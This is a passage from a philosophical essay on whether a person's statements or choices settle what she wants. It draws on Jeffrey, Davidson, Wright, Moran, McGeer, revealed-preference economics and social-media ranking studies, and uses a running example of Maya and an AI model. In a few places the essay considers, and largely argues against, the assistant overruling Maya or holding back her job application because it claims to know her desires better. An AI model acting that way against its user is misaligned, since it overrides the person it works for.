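Changing only *a* is like switching from pounds to kilograms, since it multiplies every desirability by the same amount and doesn't change the probabilities. Changing *c* alters what the person believes as well as how much she wants things. Suppose one interpreter thinks Maya gives herself an even chance of being a good teacher, and would be as pleased to learn that she would be good as sorry to learn that she wouldn't. Taking *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.5 turns his interpretation into a more hopeful one. The table also includes a bonus she might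 get this year.

| News | P, even odds | V, even odds | P, hopeful | V, hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She would be a good teacher | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| She will get the bonus | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| She won't get the bonus | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.48 | −0.50 |
| She wouldn't be a good teacher | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −2.00 |

Both interpretations rank the four pieces of news in the same order. But on the hopeful one, Maya is fairly confident that she would be a good teacher and strongly fears being a bad one. Jeffrey's equation still has to hold, so if she thinks success is three times as likely as failure, she must mind failure three times as much as she would welcome success.

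Such interpretations can differ only within limits. Suppose the even-odds interpreter gives every piece of news a desirability for Maya between −1.6 and 1.6. Then *c* must lie between about −0.6 and 0.6, and other interpreters could put her confidence that she would be a good teacher anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. If her desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, *c* would have to be 0, and the interpreters could differ only in their choice of unit.

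Unlike Brown and Jones, these two interpreters would never bet differently on a choice that depended only on Maya's preferences. Someone who agrees with Davidson might say that they don't really disagree. A day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one at 10 degrees, because in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50. Perhaps the "three times" in "she fears failure three times as much as she hopes for success" also depends only on the scale.

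The probabilities make this hard to accept. On the even-odds interpretation, Maya thinks she is more likely to be a bad teacher than to get her bonus, while on the hopeful one she thinks the opposite. She may well have a definite opinion about which is more likely. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that people's beliefs go beyond what their preferences reveal. A Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think that some events were unlikely.

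### Breaking the tie

The simplest way to break the tie is to ask Maya how likely she thinks she is to be a good teacher. If she says one in two, the even-odds interpretation fits, and if she says three in four, the hopeful one does. She doesn't have to give a number, because Joyce reports a proof that only one set of probabilities fits both a person's preferences and her ranking of possibilities by likelihood, provided that both are rational and fit together properly. Once the probabilities are fixed, so are the desirabilities, apart from the choice of unit.

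The interpreter would learn from her answer how much she fears failure, even if she didn't mention her fear or any other desire. "I'd probably be good at it" is a statement about teaching. He can learn from it even if he doubts that people are good judges of what they want, so long as he believes that Maya is sincere and understands her words.

He could also offer Maya a choice between winning £1,000 if she would be a good teacher and winning £1,000 if a coin lands heads. If she prefers to bet on her teaching, she probably thinks that her chances are better than even. Broome explains that rival decision theories get more definite results than Jeffrey's because they use preferences between gambles like these. They include gambles that nobody could arrange, such as one that brings fine weather if a coin lands heads. Joyce objects that this method requires prizes that are worth exactly the same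 whichever event occurs, and that often no such prizes exist. For example, Maya might need the £1,000 more if she had just found out that she couldn't teach.

So this example is indeterminate only for an interpreter who has nothing but Maya's preferences as evidence. An interpreter who can talk to her is just missing some evidence. Davidson's interpreter can talk to her too, but first he has to work out what she means by "likely", which he hopes to infer from her preferences. Engineers who try to infer people's desires from their behaviour have a similar problem, which they call non-identifiability.

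### What a better interpreter could still know

The argument for letting the AI overrule Maya depends on the ideal interpreter reaching a single verdict. If two ideal interpreters could disagree about whether Maya has a certain desire, the interpretivist formula has to change. The natural change is to say that she has the desire if every ideal interpreter would attribute it to her and lacks it if none would. If only some would, there is no fact of the matter about whether she has it.

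Where there is no fact of the matter, even a better interpreter has nothing more to learn. The assistant might have perfect records and still have no grounds for disbelieving Maya, because any claim that contradicted hers would be no better supported. It might have some other reason to hold back her application, but it couldn't claim to know better than she does what she wants.

This gives Maya only limited protection. If there is no fact of the matter, she isn't wrong, but she is right only if her saying so can itself settle the question. Equally good interpretations also still agree about a great deal. On both interpretations in the table, Maya would rather learn that she would be a good teacher than that she will get her bonus. If she denied this, an assistant that understood her preferences could correct her.

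An assistant will also seldom know whether it is facing indeterminacy or just lacks evidence. It may have found one interpretation that fits its records and never looked for another. If it tells Maya that fear of failure is keeping her at the firm, its success in predicting her choices won't show that the even-odds interpretation is wrong. To test that interpretation, it would have to notice it first and then ask her how good a teacher she expects to be.

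## Can saying what you want settle what you want?

If there is no fact of the matter about whether Maya wants to teach more than she wants security, she can be right in saying so only if saying so helps make it true. A statement about a desire can matter in three ways. It can be evidence of a desire the speaker would have had anyway. It can be a cause of what the speaker does later, as when a man tells his friends he wants to run a marathon and then feels he had better start training. It might also be part of what makes it true that the speaker has the desire, just as saying "I promise" is part of what makes a promise. Maya could settle what she wants simply by speaking only if her statement worked in this third way.

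### Ordering an omelette

In Dennett's *True Believers*, a diner asks for a two-egg mushroom omelette, which gives the waiter excellent evidence of what he wants. Dennett doubts that the diner could have formed such a specific desire without language. Before he ordered, three eggs might have suited him just as well. Dennett thinks that once the diner has asked for two, he has an interest in getting exactly two, because he is a man of his word.

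So the order is poor evidence of how specific his desire was beforehand, though it may cause a more specific one afterwards. It is less clear that ordering two eggs makes it true that he wants two. If the waiter brought three and the man ate them without regret, it would be more natural to say that he'd had a right to complain than that his desire had been frustrated.

Maya will have the same difficulty when she applies to train as a teacher. She has to enter a subject, an age group and a region on the form, and she puts English, secondary and London. If a school in Brighton had offered her a place that morning, she might have been just as pleased. An assistant that later treated the form as a record of what she had wanted all along would credit her with preferences she didn't have until she filled it in, and may not have had even then.

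### Wright on intention

The British philosopher Crispin Wright thinks that people's judgements about their own minds can help to make themselves true, though he argues this for intention and not for desire. Philosophers call his account judgement-dependent, because it implies that a person's own judgement, under good conditions, determines what she intends. Hossein Khani, in *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception*, sets out its form, which in plain words is:

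> If conditions C hold, then *S* intends to do *A* if and only if *S* judges that she intends to do *A*.

Conditions C require that she has the concepts she needs, is attending to the question of what she intends, and isn't deceiving herself about it.

The formula leaves open which side depends on the other. A good thermometer reads 20 degrees if and only if the temperature is 20 degrees, but the reading doesn't make the room warm. A meeting is closed if and only if the chair declares it closed, because the declaration closes it. Wright holds that intentions are like the meeting if the formula passes four tests. People must be able to know that the formula is true just by reflecting on the concept of intention. Conditions C must have real content. They mustn't presuppose any facts about what the person intends. And the best explanation of why the formula passes the first three tests must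 be that her judgements make it true that she has the intention.

The requirement of real content is the hardest to meet. Anyone will count the coins in a jar correctly as long as nothing leads her to miscount them, but this doesn't show that the number of coins depends on what she thinks. Wright uses "self-deception" for any motivated condition that could make someone wrong or ignorant about her intentions, so requiring her to be free of it comes close to requiring her to be right. He therefore removes freedom from self-deception from conditions C and holds instead that we may presume it unless we have definite evidence against it. Her judgement then determines what she intends only as long as no such evidence turns up.

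The evidence would have to be how well her statement fits her other statements and her conduct. Alex Miller objected that her intentions would then depend on this fit as well as on her judgement. Hossein Khani adds that the account is in danger of letting an interpreter's judgement, rather than her own, determine what she intends. That would bring Wright back to something like Dennett's view.

Hossein Khani's solution is to set self-deception aside. Someone who was wrong about nearly all her intentions wouldn't count as a rational agent, so the account wouldn't apply to her. He regards occasional mistakes as local failures that Wright never needed to deal with. This may be enough for a general theory of intention, but it doesn't help with Maya, who is generally rational and whose friends want to know whether she is making one of these mistakes.

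Holton (1994), in *Intention detecting*, argues that Wright conflated the question of whether people detect their intentions with the question of whether they detect the concept of intention itself. One might illustrate the difference with the metre, since a convention determines which length counts as a metre, but a tailor still has to measure the cloth. Similarly, our practice of taking people at their word might help determine which state counts as an intention, but Maya might still have to detect whether she is in that state. Her statement would then be only evidence of what she intends.

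### Davidson on intending

According to *Davidson on Pure Intending* (Hossein Khani 2021), an account like Wright's can also be found in Davidson. In "Intending", Davidson discusses people who intend to do something but haven't yet done anything about it. He identifies such an intention with an unconditional, or "all-out", judgement that the action is desirable. Someone may judge that a poisoned sweet is desirable in so far as it is sweet and undesirable in so far as it is poisonous. She can accept both judgements without intending anything. She intends to eat the sweet only when she judges, without qualification, that eating it is desirable. She may even judge this after concluding that her reasons on the whole favour doing something else, which is how Davidson explains weakness of will.

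On Hossein Khani's reading, this amounts to Wright's formula, so that under suitable conditions Maya intends to apply if and only if she judges that she intends to apply. But the judgement that applying is desirable is about an action, whereas the judgement in Wright's formula is about Maya herself. Hossein Khani answers that Davidson identified the intention with the judgement, so "Maya intends to apply" and "applying is desirable for Maya" are interchangeable. This doesn't seem to follow. If her intention *is* her judgement that applying is desirable, we may replace "she judges that applying is desirable" with "she intends to apply". The claim that she intends to apply if and only if she judges that applying is desirable then becomes the trivial claim that she intends to apply if and only if she intends to apply. Hossein Khani argues more convincingly that Davidson insisted intention can't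 be reduced to anything else, which is hard to reconcile with defining it in terms of what a person finds desirable.

Even without this reading, Davidson's essay suggests why people can settle more about their intentions than about their desires. Maya may judge that teaching is desirable insofar as she would enjoy it, and undesirable insofar as it pays badly. She can end her deliberation by deciding to apply, and she then intends to apply. But deciding doesn't cancel the qualified judgements or the desires that go with them, so she can intend to leave the firm while still wanting very much to keep her salary.

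### Making up one's mind

Agentialists hold that people have authority over their attitudes, including beliefs as well as intentions, because they make up their own minds. If someone asks a woman whether she believes that it will rain, she normally thinks about the weather, not about herself. She makes up her mind by reaching a conclusion about the weather, so she can say what she believes without looking for a belief inside her. Gareth Evans pointed this out, and Richard Moran developed the idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001).

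Moran argues that observing oneself couldn't give a person the same authority, however well she did it. McGeer retells his thought experiment in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*. In it, a woman perceives all her own attitudes with perfect accuracy but has no control over which of them come and go. A telepath could know her mind equally well without having anything wrong with him, but something is badly wrong with a person who is only a spectator of her own anger and ambitions. By the same reasoning, even if an ideal interpreter gave Maya a complete and correct list of her desires, she would still lack something that people ordinarily have when they speak for themselves.

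People speak for themselves when they make avowals, which are statements that commit them to an attitude. If Maya says "I want to teach" as an avowal, she commits herself to wanting to teach. But if she says "I suppose I must want to teach, given how often I look at the advertisements", she is offering a conjecture that her colleague could have made just as well.

McGeer thinks that Moran's ideal of rational agency doesn't suit creatures who grow up as human beings do, and she puts more weight on how people deal with one another. We can explain and predict other people much more easily if we can rely on what they say about themselves, so we hold them to what they say and learn to hold ourselves to what we say. Someone who says that she wants to teach commits herself to thinking and acting like a person who wants to. If her conduct doesn't fit, she can change it, explain it, apologize or take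 the statement back. McGeer calls her self-knowledge "maker's knowledge" because she makes her own statement true.

On this view, Maya doesn't necessarily lose her authority when she admits in March that she only liked the idea of being a pianist, since taking a statement back is one way to put things right. It is harder to say how much authority she has left after doing this five years in a row, because her friends can no longer rely on what she says each January.

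Acting on a stated desire may also produce the desire only later, or not at all. Suppose Maya says that she wants to learn the piano, practises because she has said so, and loves it by the summer. Her statement helped to cause the desire, but it may have been false when she made it. Or she might practise grimly for a year just to be consistent, as people keep promises they regret. Her words and actions would match perfectly, but we would still doubt that she wanted to play. McGeer thinks that people shape their attitudes as well as their behaviour, but some attitudes are much easier to shape than others.

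Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, begins with the intuition that self-knowledge is more direct and less prone to error than other knowledge. He connects this with responsibility. To resent what someone did is to hold her answerable for the attitudes she acted on, which would hardly be fair if she didn't know what they were. Bilgrami also distinguishes commitments from dispositions, as does Annalisa Coliva. In a passage that Hossein Khani quotes, Coliva says that we would doubt whether someone had a disposition if she never acted on it, but that a commitment can survive a failure to live up to it. A father who says he wants to be patient with his children, but shouts at them every evening, may be committed to patience and also disposed to shout, in which case what he says about his commitment is still correct.

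This protects Maya's statement, but only by treating it as a statement about a commitment. The assistant could fully accept it and still predict she will stay at the firm. And "I want" doesn't always express a commitment. For example, a man who says he wants a cigarette usually isn't endorsing smoking.

### Cravings and anticipated pleasure

Agentialism works best for desires that depend on reasons. In *Knowing what you Want*, Marcus gives the example of using a ruler to divide the breakfast bacon equally between his children. He wants to divide it equally because he has judged that this is fair, so he knows what he wants by knowing his own judgement. If someone convinced him that the older child needed more, he would presumably want to divide it differently.

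Someone who wakes in the night longing for ice cream hasn't judged that it is worth having, and may be convinced that it isn't. In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, Holton and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge argue that addictive drugs produce desires that persist even when addicts believe the drugs are worthless. Addicts usually have some control over whether they act on these desires, but they can't get rid of them by making up their minds.

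Byrne, the critic who formulated interpretivism, has proposed a way for people to know their desires without looking inward. Marcus quotes his rule: "if φ-ing is a desirable option, believe that you want to φ." A woman wondering whether she wants apple juice decides that it would taste good and concludes that she wants some. People can find out what they believe about the weather in much the same way, by thinking about the weather. But the rule won't help an addict discover his desire for a drug that he finds thoroughly undesirable.

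Marcus objects that the woman is asking about her own mind, because the juice has to taste good to *her*. He also thinks that someone who infers a desire doesn't have the usual relation to it. He imagines Issa, who is hungry but doesn't know what for. Her roommate tells her that it must be ice cream, because she is always happy when she eats it and regrets eating anything else. Issa may now know that she wants ice cream. But Marcus thinks that when she goes to the freezer, she is following her roommate's advice more than acting on her desire, because the thought of ice cream doesn't yet tempt her. Similarly, Maya's assistant might correctly tell her, from ten years of records, that she wants to teach, and she might believe it without feeling drawn to a classroom.

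On Marcus's own view, to want ice cream in this sense is to take pleasure in imagining eating it. This pleasure is a "shadow" of the pleasure of actually eating it, and it draws the person towards the freezer. She doesn't have to infer what she wants, because she is already imagining it with pleasure. Marcus thinks many larger desires are also of this kind, including desires about whom to marry and which career to choose, when the person's own enjoyment is a measure of whether she chose well.

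But imagination can mislead people. Suppose a woman longs for an affair with a film star, has one and is miserable. She could say that she wanted it but it was a mistake, or that she only thought she wanted it. Marcus considers the second way of speaking more basic. If he is right, whether she wanted the affair depends on whether she would enjoy it, and nothing she says beforehand can settle that.

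A general point Holton made in 1992 helps to explain this: something can depend on people's responses without their being infallible about it. They are infallible only if the response is a judgement about the very concept in question, made by the people who use that concept. One of his examples, which Hossein Khani reports, is popularity. A song is popular if most people judge that they like it, but each of them may wrongly think that nobody else does. Marcus makes desire depend on a response too, but the response is pleasure, not the judgement "I want this".

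On Marcus's view, if the assistant knew that Maya hates marking, it would have a reason to deny that she wants to teach, and not merely to expect that teaching would disappoint her. This seems too generous to the assistant. Marcus himself accepts that the woman did want the affair in a secondary sense, because the prospect of it attracted her. A friend who asks Maya what she wants is probably asking what attracts her, although when Maya wonders whether teaching is what she *really* wants, she may be wondering whether she would like it.

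People sometimes find out what attracts them by trying out a statement. Marcus quotes an example from the philosopher Krista Lawlor about Katherine, who doesn't know whether she wants another child. She lingers over the memory of holding a newborn while she puts away her son's outgrown clothes, and she feels something like envy when an acquaintance turns out to be pregnant. Finally she says "I want another child", and may feel at ease, which gives her more evidence. If her words alone could have made it true, she could have settled the question on the first day without any of this evidence.

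### Filling a gap and reversing a finding

Wright (2000), in *Self-Knowledge: The Wittgensteinian Legacy*, attributes to Wittgenstein a position Wright calls the Default View. On this view, we must accept what a person is willing to avow about her attitudes, and attribute no others to her, unless we can make better sense of her by overriding her account or going beyond it. This constraint is part of what it is to attribute attitudes to someone, and doesn't rest on any theory of how people know their own minds. Wright worries that refusing any further explanation may look dogmatic, but suggests that work on judgement-dependence might show why we shouldn't expect one.

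On the Default View, a person's statement can sometimes settle what she wants when interpretation otherwise leaves it open. When Maya said that she wanted a quiet life, one interpretation made her wrong about what she wanted, and an equally good one made her right by taking "quiet" to mean free of clients. Since the first makes no better sense of her, we should prefer the second. Her statement breaks the tie because what she says she wants helps determine which interpretation is correct. It provides no new evidence, since an ideal interpreter already knew what she would say if asked.

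But she can't fill every gap this way. Her word gives us no reason to choose between interpretations on which she is equally right, such as those that differ only over what "Rome" refers to. Nor can she create an appetite by announcing one. If nothing about her settles whether she is hungry for something sweet or something salty, saying "sweet" won't make her crave something sweet, even if it gets her a slice of cake.

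The Default View also doesn't cover people interpreting themselves. Wright's example is the heroine of Jane Austen's *Emma*, who learns that her friend Harriet is in love with Mr Knightley. Emma wonders why this upsets her so much, and realizes that she wants him to marry nobody but herself. She has grounds for this conclusion, so other people could reasonably ask what they are and dispute them. Maya would be in the same position if she had inferred from her gloom on Sunday evenings that she wants to teach.

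A statement has much less power to reverse a finding that the evidence supports well. Suppose Maya says that money means nothing to her, but she has turned down four teaching posts because of the salary, checks her pension every week, and would accept a fifth tomorrow if it paid as much as the firm. She has no sick parent to support, and nothing else explains her behaviour. An interpreter makes much better sense of her by saying that she wants money, and under the Default View he may say so despite her denial. According to McGeer, he would also need a reasonable account of how she went wrong, but it might be enough that she is ashamed of caring about money. Bilgrami and Coliva could add that she is committed to not caring about it, which might well be true even though she still wants it.

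But her statement could make the interpreter's finding out of date. Having said it aloud, she might be too embarrassed to refuse the next post, and after a year on half the pay she might no longer miss the money. The interpreter would then have to revise his account of what she wants now, but would have no reason to revise his account of what she wanted before.

### Maya before and after she decides

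Suppose that in March, Maya tells a friend over dinner that she wants to teach more than she wants a secure income. She has never had to weigh one against the other, and on another evening she would have said the opposite. She likes the thought of teaching and fears being poor, but nothing yet makes it true that she prefers either. Her remark hardly changes this. If her friend reminded her of it the next day, she could shrug it off without feeling she owed anyone an explanation.

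In June, she spends a weekend thinking about it, concludes that she would rather teach for half her salary, and tells her partners that she is leaving. She now intends to leave, and doesn't need evidence to know it. She also has a preference that she didn't have in March. She reached it by weighing reasons, and she relies on it when she turns away a new client and gives up the lease on her flat. An interpreter who correctly found no preference in March would be wrong to report none in June.

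Her decision hasn't settled everything about what she wants. She may still sometimes want her salary back, and the assistant can correctly keep listing security among her desires. She also doesn't know yet whether she will enjoy the classroom, so on Marcus's view it remains to be seen whether teaching is what she wanted.

In August, her partners ask her to stay on her old salary, and she agrees. She may have changed her mind, or she may never have preferred teaching and only talked herself into thinking she did. To tell which, an interpreter would need to know what she would have done if her partners had asked her on the evening she decided. If she would have agreed on the spot, she was wrong about what she wanted. If she would have refused, and gave in only after weeks of worrying about the rent, she was right in June and wants something different now. Ten years of records that end in May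 won't show which is true.

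## Do choices or statements show what a person wants?

In June Maya told her partners that she wanted to teach, and in August she agreed to stay. Many economists would give much more weight to her decision in August than to what she said in June. They distinguish revealed preferences, which an observer infers from a person's choices, from stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. They argue that, unlike talk, choices have consequences.

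### Samuelson's condition

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the idea that choices reveal preferences to a 1938 paper by the American economist Paul Samuelson. At the time, economists explained what people bought by the utility they expected from it, but most thought nobody could measure utility. Samuelson wanted to do without utility and work only with people's observable choices.

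Someone who picks one option when she could have had another reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's consistency condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that she not pick the second on another occasion when the first is available.

| Maya can choose from | Choices that meet the condition | Choices that break it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm or Ashdown School | The firm | The firm |
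| The firm, Ashdown School or Bexhill School | Bexhill School | Ashdown School |

In the middle column, Maya leaves the firm the second time, but only for a post she couldn't have had before. In the last column, she picks the firm over Ashdown and then Ashdown over the firm, so no single ranking fits both choices.

In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger condition, which also excludes longer cycles of preference, yields everything the older theory implied about what people buy. Samuelson's programme was meant to remove utility from economics, but as part of it Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a limited record of choices. Economists now use such functions to predict choices people haven't yet made.

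### Is preference anything more than choice?

One can believe that choices are the best evidence of what people prefer without believing that preferences are just choices. If preferences are just choices, "Maya prefers the firm to Ashdown" means only that she does or would choose the firm over Ashdown. Beck points out that an economist can use "preference" this way as a technical term and still mean something about her state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, that preferences are real states which economists infer from behaviour, much as physicists infer electrons.

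If Maya's preference were only a pattern in her choices, nothing she said could be evidence that she preferred something else. But if her preference is a state of mind and her choices are evidence of it, her words may be evidence of it too, and either could mislead.

Philosophers have mostly rejected the view that preference is just choice, partly because, as Davidson pointed out, choices depend on beliefs as well as desires. In an example Beck takes from Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. Daniel Hausman, who has pressed this objection, defines a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything the person considers relevant.

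The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that people also choose out of commitment, and so sometimes pick what they expect to be worse for themselves. Maya might stay at the firm only because she promised a sick partner she would. On Hausman's definition she would prefer to stay, since her promise is among the things she considers relevant. But it wouldn't follow that she'd be happier at the firm, or that she doesn't want to teach.

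Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, goes further and argues that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing something about their aims, values or norms. He imagines a dinner guest who takes nothing when there is one apple left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. This breaks Samuelson's condition, although the guest is just being polite. The last column of Maya's table could have a similar explanation. Perhaps a friend of hers also wanted to teach, and Ashdown had the only vacancy until Bexhill advertised one.

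Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists have to consider beliefs, but only when they describe the options. Sam chose what she took to be avocado, and a preference can still be a choice between options described this way. Likewise, Maya could have turned down "the only vacancy, which my friend wants" and later accepted "one of two vacancies" without being inconsistent.

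In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) explains why economists might want to leave motives out of their theories. People act from habit, impulse, duty or long deliberation, and a theory of consistent choice can cover all of these, as well as the behaviour of rats and pigeons. She also doubts that people have mental states as detailed as the theory requires. Someone may drink coffee on most mornings but tea before an important meeting. A consistent ranking has to distinguish these mornings, but the drinker may just like the taste of coffee and sometimes want to stay calm.

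Beck objects that Thoma reintroduces motives. Thoma's rule is to include a feature in an option's description if the person's belief about that feature would change her choice. The obvious reason it would is that the person cares about the feature. An economist who writes "which my friend wants" into Maya's options has already worked out something about what matters to Maya.

The objection seems right, but even if it fails, Thoma's view gives little reason to doubt that Maya wants to teach. Thoma thinks that we infer ordinary desires, such as wanting coffee, from a pattern of choices, and that they are something more than the pattern. An economist could therefore rank the firm above both schools in Maya's preferences and leave open whether she wants to teach.

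There is also a dispute about whether preferences can explain choices if they are defined as choices. If preferring the falafel just is choosing it, then "he chose it because he preferred it" means that he chose it because he chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that showing how many separate choices fit one pattern can explain them without naming a cause. That may satisfy an economist studying a market, but Maya's friends, who want to know why she stayed, would probably still ask for her reasons.

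### The trouble with asking

Statements have weaknesses too. If a friend asks Maya whether she would teach for half her salary, she can say yes without losing any money, and she has to guess how she would feel in a situation she has never faced. Her answer may also depend on who is listening. She might sound keener to a friend who teaches than to a partner who has just given her a large case, and be sincere both times.

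The wording of a question matters too. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss how the statistician Leonard Savage answered when asked what he would choose in two imaginary situations. In the first, he could have $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, he could have an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 or a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million. Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first situation and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. Together, these answers broke a rule of his own theory of rational choice.

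Savage then redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. This showed that, in both situations, the two options differed only if one of the first 11 tickets came up, and in the same way. He decided that the other 89 tickets were irrelevant and stood by his theory, but he admitted that his original answers still attracted him. It isn't obvious which description of the gambles showed what he wanted.

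Choices also vary with the circumstances. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received a mug and then said at which prices they would sell it. Everyone would leave with either a mug or some money, but the median value was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Whatever time the snack would arrive, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier. As Infante and colleagues point out, we may find these differences irrational and still not know which price or snack was the right one.

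### Setting some choices aside

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that economists follow a person's choices where those choices are consistent and accept ambiguity where they conflict. Roughly, one option is better for someone than another only if she never picks the second when the first is available. If a worker chooses an apple over a chocolate bar after lunch but the chocolate bar over the apple at four o'clock, neither is better for her under this rule.

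The rule would leave many questions open, so Bernheim and Rangel would also discard some choices as "suspect". A choice is suspect if the person misunderstood her options, for instance because she wasn't paying attention or had forgotten something important. American visitors to Britain are sometimes hurt because they look left before stepping into the road, though they know traffic comes from the right. Nobody concludes that they wanted to step in front of a car. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a suspect choice that conflicts with choices that aren't suspect.

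Statements matter even in a theory based on choice. Bernheim and Rangel accept that a choice may be suspect if the person says she overlooked or misunderstood some information. If Maya says she refused Bexhill because she misread the pension terms, her assistant should disregard that refusal. It needn't disregard it if she says only that she wishes she had accepted.

Maya can't settle the matter by choosing which of her choices should count. Suppose she would always pick teaching if she decided a month ahead, and always pick the firm on the day itself. Any choice between these two ways of deciding would also have to come in advance, so it could hardly be neutral. Some people would say she judges more clearly a month ahead, and others that she doesn't appreciate what she'd be giving up until the day itself. Bernheim and Rangel think her choices alone can't show who is right.

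Infante and colleagues object to correcting errors in people's choices to find out what they prefer. They think this assumes that a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside each person's psychology, whose preferences we could discover by correcting the person's errors. They imagine Joe, who picks either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If none of this makes either one more valuable to him overall, he can take whichever is displayed more prominently without making an error. So correcting Joe's errors might not reveal any preference between cake and fruit.

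This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that Joe must have such a preference. It is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, who base their ranking on the choices themselves and don't claim that it will cover every pair of options. Infante and colleagues treat Bernheim and Rangel's proposal as similar because it also discards choices made when someone's reasoning was impaired, but they acknowledge that it ranks options only where the remaining choices agree.

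Davidson applies the principle of charity to the whole person, so interpretivists who follow him need not believe in an inner rational agent. They can say that Joe has no preference between cake and fruit, just as Maya had none between teaching and security in March.

### What people scroll through and what they say they want

Social media companies mostly rely on choices. They predict which posts each user will click on, reply to or linger over, and put those posts at the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users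 then saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Users rated the algorithm's selection only slightly higher than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets.

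Milli and colleagues then used each person's answers to pick the best ten of the roughly twenty tweets. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. So what people say they want isn't necessarily more high-minded than what they click on. But a platform choosing from many more tweets might find some from the other side that people would welcome.

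Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a platform that tries only to please its users can still misread what they want. They compare the platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. If a post appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to stay on the platform.

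Let *q* be the chance, after each post, that the considered side still wants more, and *p* the chance that a post appeals to the impulsive side. Someone who starts reading will see on average 1/(1 − *q*) posts before she has had enough, and then another *p*/(1 − *p*) on impulse. Suppose a post is worth 2 to her while she still wants to read and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes is always worth 1.

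| | *q* | *p* | Posts she wants | Further posts | Total | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More worthwhile feed | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More tempting feed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Still more tempting feed | 0.90 | 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

A platform that measured only the length of her visits would rate the second and third feeds about equally good, but the second is worth twenty times as much to her. The fourth would produce the longest visits if she started reading, but in the model her considered side foresees this and keeps her away. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some heavy users suddenly quit.

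The model assumes that the preferences of the reflective part of the mind are the person's real ones, so it can't show that they are. Infante and colleagues would also question whether this part has a complete set of preferences of its own. It may do no more than help when impulse and habit run into difficulty.

More recently, researchers have built social media feeds from what people say they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who had been interviewed about their preferences chose the resulting feed over a baseline 48 per cent of the time, chose the baseline 29 per cent of the time, and had no preference 23 per cent of the time. Of those who instead set out their preferences by hand in a structured format, 33 per cent preferred the new feed, 28 per cent the baseline, and 37 per cent neither. Stated preferences may therefore be a better guide to what people want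 when an interviewer draws them out.

People may also recognize a value in a feed without wanting to read more of it. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 participants compared pairs of feeds, one ranked by engagement and the other by a value that mattered to them. They judged which feed contained more content reflecting that value, so even a correct answer wouldn't show which feed they preferred.

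*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes young adults who built their own news feeds. These feeds had even less in common with a feed designed to maximize engagement than randomly generated feeds did. The participants said they wanted politically diverse views, but their own feeds exposed them to opposing views only about as much as before. The researchers counted these feeds as stated preferences, though selecting stories is also a way of choosing. The participants' general statements about diversity and their selection of particular stories were both deliberate, but they didn't quite match.

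### Weighing words against conduct

Saying "I want to teach" is one of the things Maya does, so interpretivists don't have to decide whether words or choices are the true standard for what she wants. Her interpreter has to make sense of that statement along with her job applications, her refusals and her visit to the school. But he still has to decide how much each should count.

An interpreter who lacks evidence can ask how likely Maya would be to say or do something if she didn't have the desire. Suppose her assistant starts with even odds that she wants to teach, and estimates that wanting to teach would make her three times as likely to say so and half as likely to refuse a teaching post. Her statement raises the odds to 3 to 1, and one refusal lowers them to 3 to 2. Four unrelated refusals would lower them to 3 to 16. But if all four posts had the same salary and she refused them because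 of it, the last three refusals are hardly new evidence. Similarly, a platform that has a thousand clicks and one survey answer from someone should not treat each click as separate evidence, since a single bad habit may account for most of them.

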